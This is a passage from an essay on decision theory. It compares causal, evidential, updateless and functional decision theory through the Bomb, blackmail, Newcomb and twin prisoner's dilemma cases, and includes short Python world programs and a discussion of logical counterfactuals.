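Another commenter's example avoids this. A reliable predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the bettor stands to win two dollars or lose one. After the toss, a loser may pay up or back out, and a winner may demand the money. The predictor honours the demand only if it forecasts that she would have paid had she lost. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out after a loss, because paying then gains her nothing. The predictor foresees this, so she never collects when she wins, and the bet is worth nothing to her. The bet is worth ½ × $2 − ½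 × $1, or 50 cents, to an agent who pays her losses. Here the payment comes after the result, as taking the box does in the Bomb case, and paying seems much more sensible than burning. But a follower of Guaranteed Payoffs can still say that, once the loser has lost, she would do best to keep her dollar.

MacAskill separately objected to judging by earlier probabilities. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities avocado is better, yet she should obviously have the hummus. Demski answers that the earlier probabilities apply to policies. "Choose whichever I turn out to like" does better by those probabilities than "choose avocado whatever happens", and by following it she takes the hummus. This answer seems complete to me, since learning about one's tastes usually changes nothing that a predictor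 has done. The Bomb case is different because the agent's output on one input affects what happens when she receives another.

Some readers suspected that the example was convincing because it was horrifying. One asked whether people would press a button that pays $100 and has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death. Many would refuse, although they take larger risks for smaller rewards every day. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. With an error rate of *e*, a policy of taking Left costs 1,000*e* dollars on average and a policy of taking Right costs 100(1 − *e*), so Left is the better policy whenever *e* is below 1/11. An agent who sees the fine in Left and still follows that policy pays $900 more than she has to. Her act isn't horrifying, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs for the same reason as in the original example.

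### Paying one dollar to a blackmailer

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* contains parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, along with his reasons for rejecting the theory. In his main example, a man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain he will never face such a situation again. Functional decision theory tells him to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this advice insane because the man is already being blackmailed, and nothing he does now can change that.

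One commenter replied that the theory doesn't always refuse, since the size of the demand matters. The arithmetic bears this out. Suppose the blackmailer mispredicts with probability *e* and threatens only the people she expects to pay. A man whose policy is to refuse gets a threat with probability *e* and is ruined. A man whose policy is to pay gets one with probability 1 − *e* and loses the amount of the demand. Refusing is the better policy when

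*e* × ruin < (1 − *e*) × demand.

If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and the blackmailer wants $99,000, the victim should refuse as long as she is wrong less than about half of the time. If she wants $1, he should refuse only if she is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. The Bomb case meets the same condition, with $100 as the demand and the bomb as the ruin. So functional decision theorists do take the stakes into account. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for the theory to recommend refusing to pay $1, which is all his objection needs.

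Another reply, by a forum user called dxu, questions whether the man knows that he is really being blackmailed. The blackmailer has to imagine threatening him before she decides whether to do it, and the imagined man would find himself in the same situation. If the man would refuse, he is probably the imagined one. Schwarz said that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. Even if the imagined man has no experiences, the blackmailer's forecast depends on the imagined man's answer, but that is again a fact about the policy and doesn't show that the real man has a reason to refuse.

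A reader of Schwarz's post proposed a case that involves no danger, and Schwarz tidied it up. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20 instead of $10 because she has worked out that functional decision theory would have him hand back $9 if she asked for it on Friday, and this amuses her. On Friday she asks. Under the theory, Fred should hand back the $9, because he then ends up with $11, whereas he would have received only $10 if the theory told him to keep the money. But Fred already has the $20 and Alice can't take it from him, so most people would presumably keep it all.

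A functional decision theorist thinks the man who pays the blackmailer is irrational, while Schwarz thinks the man who refuses is irrational. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Philosophers debated this question long before anyone proposed functional decision theory, and Schwarz complains in his report that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't mention that debate. In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier considers people who are disposed to cooperate with others of the same kind, even when cheating would pay. They tend to do better than people who always maximise, because others can often recognise them and are willing to deal with them. Gauthier holds that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too. On this view, it is rational for someone to keep her side of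 a bargain after the other party has kept his, even though she would gain by breaking it.

Derek Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it was rational to acquire the disposition that produces it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill them, and since threats no longer work on him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit sees no paradox in this, because it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

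MacAskill similarly distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which an agent follows in practice. A chess player wins by checkmate but plays better by following rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. MacAskill suggests that a causal decision theorist can evaluate everything by its effects, including acts, characters and rules. She can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that if others can tell what sort of person she is, or if she will play again, a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He calls this view global causal decision theory, and thinks it keeps what is attractive about functional decision theory without implying that an agent should pick up a bomb.

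Demski replied that global causal decision theory can also evaluate an algorithm's output on a given input. If intervening on that output also changes what the simulation returned, then Left is the best output in the Bomb case by MacAskill's own standard. The theory therefore implies both that Left is the best output and that Right is the best act. MacAskill could accept this, since he is happy to evaluate different things separately. But the agent has to take one of the boxes, and someone who believes she is choosing her algorithm's output will take Left.

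### The power to bind oneself

Another defence of choosing act by act is to blame bad results on the agent's circumstances. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) examines a suggestion by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves to a plan. He calls this the Binding Principle.

In their example, Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve half of an apple, then half of what remains, and so on, faster and faster, so that he has offered her infinitely many pieces after two minutes. Each piece is worth as much to her as its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because no single piece makes the difference between a finite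 and an infinite number. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself in advance to accept only the first hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. According to the Binding Principle, she was unable to commit herself, but she wasn't irrational.

Meacham models binding as an extra act. At each point in her decision tree, Eve can pick any complete strategy and go directly to the outcome it would have produced, which is close to giving her a choice among policies. The extra act is needed because willpower isn't enough. If Eve always carries out her plans but plans each choice as standard decision theory recommends, she will still eat the whole apple.

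The principle would protect evidential decision theory in transparent Newcomb, but not causal decision theory in Newcomb's original problem. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself before she looks at the boxes will commit to taking one, so she loses because she lacks that ability. If the predictor made its forecast before a causal decision theorist was born, no commitment of hers can affect it, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even if she can bind herself. Meacham concludes that we should reject the principle, which he thinks has the same faults as an older appeal to mixed acts, which leave the choice to chance. If he is right, defenders of choosing act by act can't dismiss their agents' predictable losses by saying that the agents couldn't commit.

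Brian Hedden's view supports the opposite answer. In *Time-slice rationality*, he argues that when we evaluate rationality, a person's earlier and later selves are related in the same way as two different people. Rationality applies to the person as she is at one time. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* points out that she can still care about her future, but only through the desires she has now. It follows that an earlier self's plan has no special authority. If yesterday's self would have wanted her to take Left, that gives her no more reason to burn than a stranger's wish would.

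Hedden has to explain why broken plans look irrational. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back, so that she has her banana again and is ten cents poorer. Doody says she looks irrational because we want to be able to tell flattering but believable stories about ourselves, and she has passed up a chance to hide something unflattering. If that is right, the feeling that an agent should stick to her policy may be evidence about her self-image and not about rationality.

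However, Hedden's view doesn't rule out taking Left. An updateless agent need not defer to her past self, because she might now give weight to what happens in the cases where the box is empty. His view does remove the argument that she must take Left because she would once have wanted to.

### What a causal decision theorist would turn herself into

An agent who can rewrite her own code literally chooses a program. Demski argues that this gives functional decision theory an advantage, because causal and evidential decision theorists who could pick a procedure for later problems would often prefer functional decision theory to their own, while a functional decision theorist would keep hers. Meacham calls the same test self-recommendation, a term he takes from Brian Skyrms. A rule recommends itself if the agents who follow it act in the way the rule would rate best. He sets aside agents who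 expect to forget things, change their desires or break the rule, since any rule might advise against relying on such agents. Evidential decision theory still fails the test in transparent Newcomb, and causal decision theory fails it in Satan's Apple.

But failing the test doesn't mean a causal decision theorist would rewrite herself to follow functional decision theory. Suppose she rewrites her code on Monday and will play two Newcomb games on Friday, one with a predictor who examined her on Sunday and one with a predictor who will examine her on Tuesday. Each predictor is right 99% of the time.

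- Her new code can influence Tuesday's forecast. Code that takes one box in that game is worth $990,000, and code that takes both is worth $11,000.
- Sunday's forecast is finished and the money is either in the box or not. Code that takes both boxes in that game is worth $1,000 more in either case.

So she writes code that takes one box if the predictor examined her after the rewrite and both boxes if it examined her before. Decision theorists sometimes call the result "Son of CDT". The Sunday predictor can foresee this, so she will probably find its box empty. A functional decision theorist would take one box in both games, as long as both predictors modelled the function she runs on Friday.

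The same reasoning applies to the bomb. The predictor in MacAskill's story is long dead, and a causal decision theorist who rewrites herself after the simulation has run would gain nothing by writing "take Left" for that input. Her rewrite could support taking Left only if she made it before the simulation. The argument from self-modification therefore gives causal decision theorists a reason to adopt good policies for future predictions, but not to follow a policy that would have been good if they had adopted it sooner.

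### Does the designer's answer settle the agent's?

One could avoid the timing problem by considering a designer who builds the agent before any prediction is made. A commenter on MacAskill's essay used this idea to restate functional decision theory in causal terms. The designer's choice of code causes both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast, so causal decision theory tells the designer to build an agent that takes one box. On this proposal, the right act in any problem is what an agent would do if it were built as causal decision theory recommends.

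This argument needs Gauthier's premise to connect the designer to the agent. A designer might have good reason to build something irrational, as Parfit's man had good reason to take the drug. Schwarz adds that what a designer should build depends on the environment. If somebody is going to punish functional decision theorists, an engineer shouldn't build one. MacAskill makes the same point about choosing a theory for one's child, and notes that an engineer would install rough rules of thumb anyway, since no brain could do the calculations any of these theories require. Functional decision theorists usually respond that punishing someone for her theory is unfair, which raises the question of which problems should count in judging a decision theory.

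An engineer might also prefer to change what the agent wants. Schwarz points out that blackmailers would also tend to avoid a vengeful causal decision theorist who would rather be ruined along with her blackmailer than pay. Her refusal would be rational by ordinary standards because she prefers it. For a world like ours, he says he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others. Two such agents would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each cared as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own. One commenter objected that if we may adjust an agent's goals whenever her strategy does badly, we can no longer tell a good decision theory from a bad one. That seems a fair point about comparing theories, but it doesn't support the claim that the designer's choice reveals which theory is correct, because an engineer can get the same refusal and the same cooperation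 without functional decision theory.

Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theory departs from what the engineer would want. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant remaining childless, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory, he should have children. An engineer designing the man today would have him remain childless, because the man's design could not affect what his father did.

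Commenters replied that the father can't have faced quite the same choice. His reason would have had to come from his own father, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz pointed out that the son only needs evidence that his father's situation was the same. Without a precise account of how the two men's choices are linked, it is hard to say what the theory would recommend.

### Demski's test: put the procedure into the problem

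Demski has since offered a more careful defence, which starts by defining a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe a decision-point, which consists of an agent's current beliefs and desires and the available acts. On Demski's definition, a decision problem is a process that takes a whole decision procedure, runs it on one or more decision-points, and returns a world and a utility. The process may involve chance, and it may run the procedure on situations that never occur, but it has no access to the procedure's code. A procedure is good if it has a high average utility across many such problems.

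This lets us check whether a given agent could really face a given problem. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it assigns to the agent match what happens when the procedure faces the problem. The smoking case isn't calibrated for a causal decision theorist. She smokes, and if she knows that agents like her always smoke, she can't also believe that her smoking is evidence about whether she has the lesion. Transparent Newcomb is calibrated, because a predictor can work out what any procedure would do on seeing a particular box. On all calibrated problems, the updateless choice has the highest average utility.

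In the Bomb case, this test compares the average results of the two policies, and Left has the better average. MacAskill would presumably answer that he was asking about the decision-point. Demski replies that an agent is more than one decision-point. The parts of an organism serve common purposes, which is why a heart pumps blood and an animal's teeth suit its food, and good advice likewise shouldn't make a single agent's decisions work against one another. This directly contradicts Hedden, who holds that an agent's decisions at different times need no more unity than those of different people.

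Demski doesn't claim to have settled the matter. A stricter kind of calibration requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even when a predictor is only imagining her, so that she knows she might be imaginary. Under that requirement, an agent who updates on her input can do well too, and Demski is open to the idea that the two versions are equally general. Updateless decision theory also needs a set of starting probabilities, which the problem doesn't supply, whereas causal and evidential decision theorists can work from their current beliefs. Demski also thinks an agent may refuse the counterfactual mugger if she wants utility in the real world and not in some other one.

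### What could the agent who takes Left be thinking?

Given that concession, the answer seems to depend on what the agent cares about. On the most common reading, she cares about every possible world in proportion to its original probability. Facing the bomb, she accepts her death because agents like her save $100 in nearly every other case. Her choice is then consistent, but she has to value the savings of people who, as far as she can tell, don't exist.

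It also excludes a common form of selfishness. A person who cares only about herself as she exists here and now could reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter because the simulation is about to end, and if she is real, she should take Right. Dai's utility function can't express that preference, because it scores histories of the world without marking anyone as "me". A commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that such a person would still want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Another replied that if she hasn't made that commitment, it is rational for her to take Right, and the first agreed.

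McAllister suggests a different reading, in which the agent cares only about the actual world and, within it, only about whether her present act maximises a fixed function. Her builder chose that function because it led to good results on average, but to her it defines what is right. She is a kind of deontologist, someone who follows a rule for its own sake. When she pays the counterfactual mugger, she loses $100 but gains the satisfaction of having done the right thing, which is all she wanted. McAllister concludes that nobody can truly mug her. If Omega asked for utility instead of money, she could not hand any over, because whatever she did would maximise her utility.

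McAllister offers this as a way of understanding such agents. It covers only agents whose utility is a weighted sum over possible worlds, Σ pr(Pᵢ) × uᵢ(Eᵢ), where pr(Pᵢ) is the original probability of world Pᵢ and uᵢ scores its history Eᵢ. It explains how an agent could take Left without regret, but it gives no reason to become such an agent, since someone could just as well build an agent who gets her satisfaction from taking both boxes. It also changes the Bomb case, because MacAskill meant burning to death to be much worse for the agent than losing $100.

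A third reading treats the theory as an account of commitment and accepts its critics' use of the word "rational". Everyone agrees that it can be beneficial to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. So an agent could resolve now to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. If she later faces the bomb, she can admit that taking Left is irrational and take it out of loyalty to her earlier self. People do something similar when they decide in the evening to get up early and then do it without wanting to. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution when facing a bomb is a psychological question.

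Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, uses nearly the same formula but makes it a rule of rational choice, so that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act. The commitment reading is a weaker claim and so is easier to accept. On that reading, the only advice about rationality is to make the resolution early, because doing so will bring better results. That reason has the same limit as the causal decision theorist's rewrite, since a resolution made today can't improve a forecast made yesterday. Supporters reply that hardly anyone has yet been predicted in enough detail for this to matter. But the woman with the bomb has been, and if the predictor ran the simulation before she made her resolution, the resolution did nothing to keep the bomb out of the box.

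## Should the world take the agent's strategy as an argument or contain its code?

MacAskill specifies in his bomb case that a predictor simulated the agent, so everyone who argues about the case can see which parts of it depend on what she would do. They disagree only about whether that dependence gives her a reason to take Left. An agent outside a thought experiment may have to work out for itself what depends on its output. Theorists disagree about whether that work is part of decision theory, and this is a disagreement about how to write a world program.

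### Newcomb's problem written twice

In one approach, the world program leaves the agent's behaviour unspecified and takes a strategy as its argument. "Strategy" here means the same as "policy".

```python
def World(strategy):
    forecast = strategy("two boxes")
    box_b = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    if strategy("two boxes") == "one box":
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
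```

`World` can call the strategy any number of times, or not at all. Some calls stand for real decisions and others for predictions. Here the first call is the forecast and the second is the choice. Apart from its argument, `World` may not refer to the agent's choices, and the strategy learns nothing about the world except what `World` passes to it. This strategy-as-argument form has four parts:

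- A world takes a strategy and returns an outcome.
- A preference ranks the outcomes.
- A strategy takes an observation and returns a decision.
- A decision theory takes a description of a world and a preference, and returns a strategy.

Solving Newcomb's problem then requires two ordinary calculations. `World` returns $1,000,000 for the strategy of taking one box and $1,000 for the strategy of taking both, so the decision theory should return the one-box strategy.

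In the embedded form, the world program has no argument and the agent's code sits inside it as a subroutine.

```python
def agent():
    ...  # the agent's full source code

def world():
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == "one box" else 0
    if agent() == "one box":
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent. The function `agent()` returns a number that stands for an action, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns the resulting utility. `world()` returns the same number on every run, and it takes no argument through which anyone could supply a different strategy.

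The agent's decision is now also a fact about the world, so it can be evidence about other facts. For example, someone who notices that he is putting off his work by looking at cat pictures might infer that the air in the room is stale.

Dai's theory belongs with the embedded form, although his examples can suggest otherwise. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the program for counterfactual mugging represents Omega's forecast with a line that mentions S by name, so a reader can see that the forecast depends on the agent. But the theory doesn't require such a line. Dai says that an agent with input X may ignore a world program if the program never calls S on X and is also logically independent of what S returns. The second condition would be unnecessary if every dependence showed up as a call.

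### What the gap is good for

Supporters of the two forms debated them on LessWrong, the community blog where Nesov and Dai published their theories. The discussion was about an agent that can simulate its own predictor. One commenter, who was writing a formal treatment of decision theory, thought the puzzle came from confusing strategies with decision theories. In the strategy-as-argument form, the predictor is part of `World`. It can run the agent's strategy but can't access the reasoning that produced it, so a puzzle about a predictor that studies this reasoning is badly posed.

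A critic answered that a world program shouldn't have any inputs, because the agent lives in the world and so the world contains the agent's decision theory. The commenter thought this gave up the strategy-as-argument form's distinctions between a question (the world), its answer (the strategy) and the method for finding the answer (the decision theory). It also allowed problems the commenter considered stupid, such as one that pays a dollar if the agent's source code is a prime number.

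The gap also makes missing details easier to notice, because anyone who writes `World` has to decide what the agent observes on each call and which calls are predictions. The commenter compared decision theories to compiler optimisations, each of which is valid only under checkable conditions.

For causal decision theory, the conditions are that `World` calls the strategy on only finitely many inputs and takes them in a fixed order, without going back to an earlier one. One can then try every output for the last call, keep the best, and do the same for each earlier call in turn, with the later outputs already filled in. This works because changing a later output can't change how likely the agent was to be in an earlier situation. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet these conditions because `World` calls the strategy twice on the same input. Working backwards, the best output is "both boxes" for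 the second call and "one box" for the first, but a function can't return two different outputs for the same input.

The commenter regarded the choice between the forms as a refactoring, a reorganisation of code that does not change what it does. That is true in one direction, because anyone who has `World` and the agent's code can put the code into the gap, making `World(agent)` an embedded world program. Going back is harder. The world must use only the agent's outputs, since a program that reads the agent's code has no equivalent that receives only a function. Someone must also find every place where the world depends on those outputs and replace it with a call to the strategy.

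The critic accepted that an agent can't control every embedded world, and suggested defining a class of "fair" world programs that separate neatly into agent and environment. That would meet the requirement about outputs, but it wouldn't help find the places where the agent is embedded in the world program.

### A copy under another name

Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent will choose by running a copy of the agent's code that differs only in its name and the names of its symbols.

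```python
def world2():
    box_b = 1000000 if agent2() == "one box" else 0
    if agent() == "one box":
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

The program `agent2()` always returns what `agent()` returns, so `world2()` describes the same situation as `world()`. But the name `agent` now appears only once. A commenter, Drahflow, proposed a simple method that works for `world()`. The agent replaces the call to itself in the world's source code with each possible action, and returns the action with the highest payoff. The method gives this table for `world2()`.

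| Visible call replaced with | If `agent2()` returns "one box" | If `agent2()` returns "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| "one box" | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| "both boxes" | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The second row is $1,000 better in both columns, so the agent takes both boxes. The copy goes through the same reasoning and also returns "both boxes", which leaves box B empty and the agent with $1,000. Only the top left and bottom right cells could ever be the real outcome, but the method treats the forecast as settled and ends up with the causal decision theorist's table from Newcomb's problem. (The agent has to compare the rows by reasoning about them. If it tried to run the edited programs, `agent2()` would begin its own search, which would call a copy of the agent again, and so on forever.)

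In the strategy-as-argument form, the world program may refer to the agent's choices only through its argument, and one of the critics asked how to enforce this. The commenter said a compiler could check that the program defines every symbol it uses. But `world2()` would pass that check if its author included the full text of `agent2()`. The critic then imagined hiding the copy further by scrambling its code and running it in an emulator inside a browser on a simulated computer, within a world program that also contains a planet and a few billion people. The copy would still return what the agent returns, but no check on the symbols would reveal the connection.

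No algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. So no procedure can take an arbitrary world program that contains the agent's code and reliably find every place where it depends on the agent, though particular copies may be easy to spot.

### A challenge written before the response

The commenter replied that this kind of copying breaks the rules. `World` is a challenge and the strategy is the response, so whoever writes `World` doesn't know the strategy yet. `World` may include copies of the agent, but its author must also write down the rule that produces them. Otherwise `World` contains unrelated agents that happen to resemble the agent.

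The critic pointed out that someone can copy an agent's code without knowing its strategy. Suppose an engineer finishes the code on Monday. On Tuesday a casino copies it into a forecasting machine, changes all the names and writes the rest of the game. On Wednesday the agent reads the rules and works out its strategy. Nobody knew the strategy on Tuesday, but the machine's forecast already depended on it. So the order in which people write things down doesn't guarantee that the world is independent of the strategy.

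The demand for a copying rule is more reasonable, because two games can look the same when one agent plays and differ when another does. Suppose the casino has two machines. The first runs Alice's code no matter who is playing, and the second runs the current player's code. Alice takes one box. Bob runs on different code, and his choice doesn't affect hers.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
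| Bob takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Bob takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Bob should take both boxes at the first machine and one box at the second. If the casino published only the machine's code and not how that code was chosen, he couldn't tell which game he was playing. The commenter is right that the rule for choosing the code is part of the problem, and in Bob's case the code in the first machine belongs to an unrelated agent.

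The machines are equivalent for Alice because both run her code when she plays. But if someone writes the first machine as a world program with a gap for the player's strategy, the forecast is a fixed block of code outside the gap, so the best strategy is to take both boxes. Alice would get $1,000 by following that advice. To advise her correctly, the program's author has to recognise her code in the forecast and replace it with a call to the strategy.

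The strategy-as-argument form suits a theorist who invents a problem to see how different agents do in it. She knows where the agent's copies are because she put them there. Alice can't count on knowing where they are because, as the critic pointed out, we don't get to choose the real world.

The commenter noticed that by this point the two sides were partly talking past each other. The commenter knew of no important feature of the world that wouldn't fit the format of question, answer and procedure. The critic asked who would produce a suitable description, without denying that one exists, and remarked that every solvable question has an answer that somebody could write on a sheet of paper. Knowing that such an answer exists doesn't help anyone find it, and knowing that some correct version of `World` exists likewise doesn't help an agent that has only `world2()`.

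### Controlling a program that has no inputs

The embedded form needs its own account of how an agent can affect anything, because `world2()` has no variables and its code fully determines what it returns. An engineer controlling a machine, by contrast, can usually adjust a variable, such as the setting of a valve. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains how an agent could control `world2()` without one. Its version of `world2()` is more general than the renamed copy, because `agent2()` only has to compute the same output as `agent()` and may otherwise be completely different.

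Nesov thinks a problem statement shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the agent, and that the agent should work out the dependence from its own definition and the world's. He argues that telling the agent about a dependence can even do harm, and gives an example in which the world program receives the agent's action as an argument.

```python
def world3(action):
    box_b = 1000000 if agent2() == "one box" else 0
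    if action == "one box":
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

The function shows how the payoff depends on `action`, so an agent is inclined to vary only `action` and hold the forecast fixed. Nesov calls this explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to replace the argument with `agent()`, ignore where the replacement was made, and look for all the dependences from scratch. The result is equivalent to `world2()`, and the agent then gives equal weight to how its choice and the forecast depend on it.

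`world3` breaks the rules of the strategy-as-argument form by making the forecast outside the argument, so this example doesn't refute the form. It shows what happens when someone wrongly believes they have followed the rules.

An agent can look for dependences because it doesn't know everything that follows from its own code. The output of `world2()` is fixed, but the agent may be unable to work it out before deciding. Statements about its own decision differ from other facts it hasn't established, because the agent makes them true or false by deciding. It can combine these statements with what it knows about `agent2()` and conclude that `world2()` returns $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box. Nesov calls a statement like this a moral argument because it justifies an action. Finding such statements by searching for proofs has its own difficulties.

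Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent acts from every place in the world whose behaviour it can infer from its decision. He credits Yudkowsky with the idea that a decision can control the world through more than one point, and Dai with the first method for an agent to infer those points automatically.

In a comment under the post, Nesov lets the player in the world program be `agent3()`, which, like `agent2()`, computes the agent's output in its own way. The agent's own code then appears nowhere in the world program, so Drahflow's method has no call to replace. The agent can still reason as before if it can establish that `agent2()` and `agent3()` both produce the same output as it does.

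Nesov's programs also leave out observations. A reader called Perplexed asked whether `world()` could pass arguments to `agent()`, for instance to tell each of two players which one it is. Nesov answered that the agent could instead choose a program with parameters. The agent would choose once, without regard to any observation, but the program would respond differently to different observations. This is the policy of UDT1.1 again, so an agent can choose a whole function even when the world contains its code instead of taking its strategy as an argument.

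In Drahflow's method, the agent also receives the world's source code as an argument. Nesov pointed to `world2()` in reply and added that his agent takes no parameters because it knows the world program. Drahflow thought an agent with this argument would be more general. A decision theory already works like this in the strategy-as-argument form. Nesov agreed up to a point, but noted that an agent might know facts about its world that it couldn't work out from the program alone, or couldn't work out in time. Will Sawin, another reader, added that outside toy examples the agent has to consider many possible worlds and their probabilities, which are part of the agent rather than passed to it.

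Nesov's own example relies on a fact that the agent can't derive. He stipulates that `agent2()` is known to compute the same output as `agent()`. A defender of the strategy-as-argument form could object that this stipulation still marks the dependence, but in a sentence beside the program instead of as an argument inside it.

The complaint is fair for `world2()`, but with the embedded form the agent can discover the fact for itself. If the predictor runs a renamed copy, for example, the agent could compare the copy with its own code and find that only the names differ. The agent might not recognize a copy scrambled inside several emulators, and it would then probably take both boxes and find the second one empty. So the embedded form describes Alice's problem correctly, but doesn't guarantee that she can solve it.

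### Functional decision theory as program search

An account of functional decision theory from June 2026 uses the strategy-as-argument form to make the theory look simple. It defines two programs. `Policy` receives a sequence of observations and returns actions, and `Env`, the environment, receives a policy and returns a utility. Both can be as complicated as any program. The agent then chooses

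Policy* = argmax Env(Policy),

which means the policy for which `Env` returns the highest number. In principle the agent lists all possible policies, runs the environment on each one and keeps the best.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its identical twin.

```python
def twin_game(policy):
    mine = policy()
    theirs = policy()
    payoffs = {
        ("cooperate", "cooperate"): 10,
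        ("cooperate", "defect"): -20,
        ("defect", "cooperate"): 20,
        ("defect", "defect"): -5,
    }
    return payoffs[(mine, theirs)]
```

The agent searches over two policies, always cooperate and always defect. The environment returns 10 for the first and −5 for the second, so the agent cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure, Omega calls `policy()` once to fill the box and the agent calls it again to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares use special diagrams and a notion of logical dependence to describe the link between an agent and its twin, but here that link is a function that the program calls twice.

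`Env` only calls the policy and uses what it returns, so despite the name, these examples don't search for a program in any sense that matters. If the lamp controller from the beginning were the agent, an environment like this would give the same score to `by_table`, `by_sum` and every other program that reverses the sensor. A search through all programs would test that same function repeatedly and could not rank any of these programs above another.

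Under the definition, an environment that receives a program could read the program's text or count its steps, but the examples are about choosing between functions. The agent also chooses its whole policy before it observes anything, so the account is closer to UDT1.1 than to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

The renamed copy causes the same problem here as before. Suppose that `twin_game` obtained the second player's move from `twin()`, a full copy of the agent's code under another name, instead of calling `policy()` again. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets 20 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If the twin defects, the agent gets −5 by defecting and −20 by cooperating. The search therefore selects defection whatever `twin()` returns. The twin runs the same code, so it also defects, and each gets −5 instead of the 10 they would get if both cooperated. The rule for choosing a policy hasn't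 changed, but the result is now the one that functional decision theorists criticise in causal decision theory. The original program produced cooperation because its programmer had written the second call to `policy()` into the environment by hand.

On this account, constructing the environment program is an open practical problem for every decision theory. This seems to understate the difficulty for functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist also needs a model of the world, but she can give the right advice by her own standards without knowing whether her opponent's code matches hers. A functional decision theorist needs to know this, because the match makes her recommendation differ from the causal one.

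Several other problems remain open. The list of policies is usually infinite. If an environment depends on whether some arbitrary program halts, nobody can compute its value in general. Two agents that predict each other by simulation could each wait forever for the other to finish, although random policies might avoid this in practice.

The account also offers a diagnosis of causal decision theory, based on adding a line to Newcomb's problem in which something overrides the agent's choice after Omega has run the policy. If a cosmic ray then flipped a bit in a one-boxing agent and made it take both boxes, the agent would leave with $1,001,000. On this view, causal decision theorists assume they can interrupt the running program in a way Omega can't foresee, while functional decision theorists assume they can choose only the policy. The dispute would then be about what the environment is like,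 not about how to choose.

Causal decision theorists needn't accept this description. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can know that the predictor foresaw her choice and that box B is probably empty. She imagines an intervention only to calculate what each act would cause, and she can do this without believing that she resembles a cosmic ray. The extra line represents her calculation in code, but she and the one-boxer still disagree about how to evaluate her options.

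The program-search account makes it easy to compare cooperation with defection. Each candidate policy is a different program, and the environment can run with each of them, so the comparison is between the results of two real calculations. Alice can't make that comparison from inside `world2()` because her code is already in place and returns only one of the two answers. To consider the other, she has to suppose that a fixed program returns something it doesn't.

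## If the code fixes the output, what does it mean to consider another output?

A deterministic program returns the same output every time it gets the same input. Suppose an agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note in this world program:

```python
def world():
    if agent() == "five":
        return 5
    return 10
```

Suppose also that `agent()` returns "ten". Anyone who has its code can check this by running it, so the statement "`agent()` returns 'five'" is false in the same way as "7 + 5 = 13". But to compare its options, the agent has to ask what it would get if it returned "five". If it adds the assumption that `agent()` returns "five" to what it knows about its code, it can prove both that `agent()` returns "ten" and that it doesn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it can also prove that taking the $5 would get it $1 million.

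Ordinary counterfactuals don't cause this trouble. Someone who wonders what would have happened if a vase hadn't broken can drop the fact that it broke, along with whatever led to it, and keep the rest of what she knows. The agent has no such fact to drop, because its output follows from its code by calculation alone. Supposing that a fixed computation gave an output it doesn't give is called a logical counterfactual. Functional decision theory faces this problem because, as *Decisions with non logical counterfactuals request for input* points out, the theory's alternatives are logical statements about the agent's own decision function, and some of them must be false.

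Choosing a whole policy doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's code fixes the policy too. So *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate insights.

### Impossible suppositions

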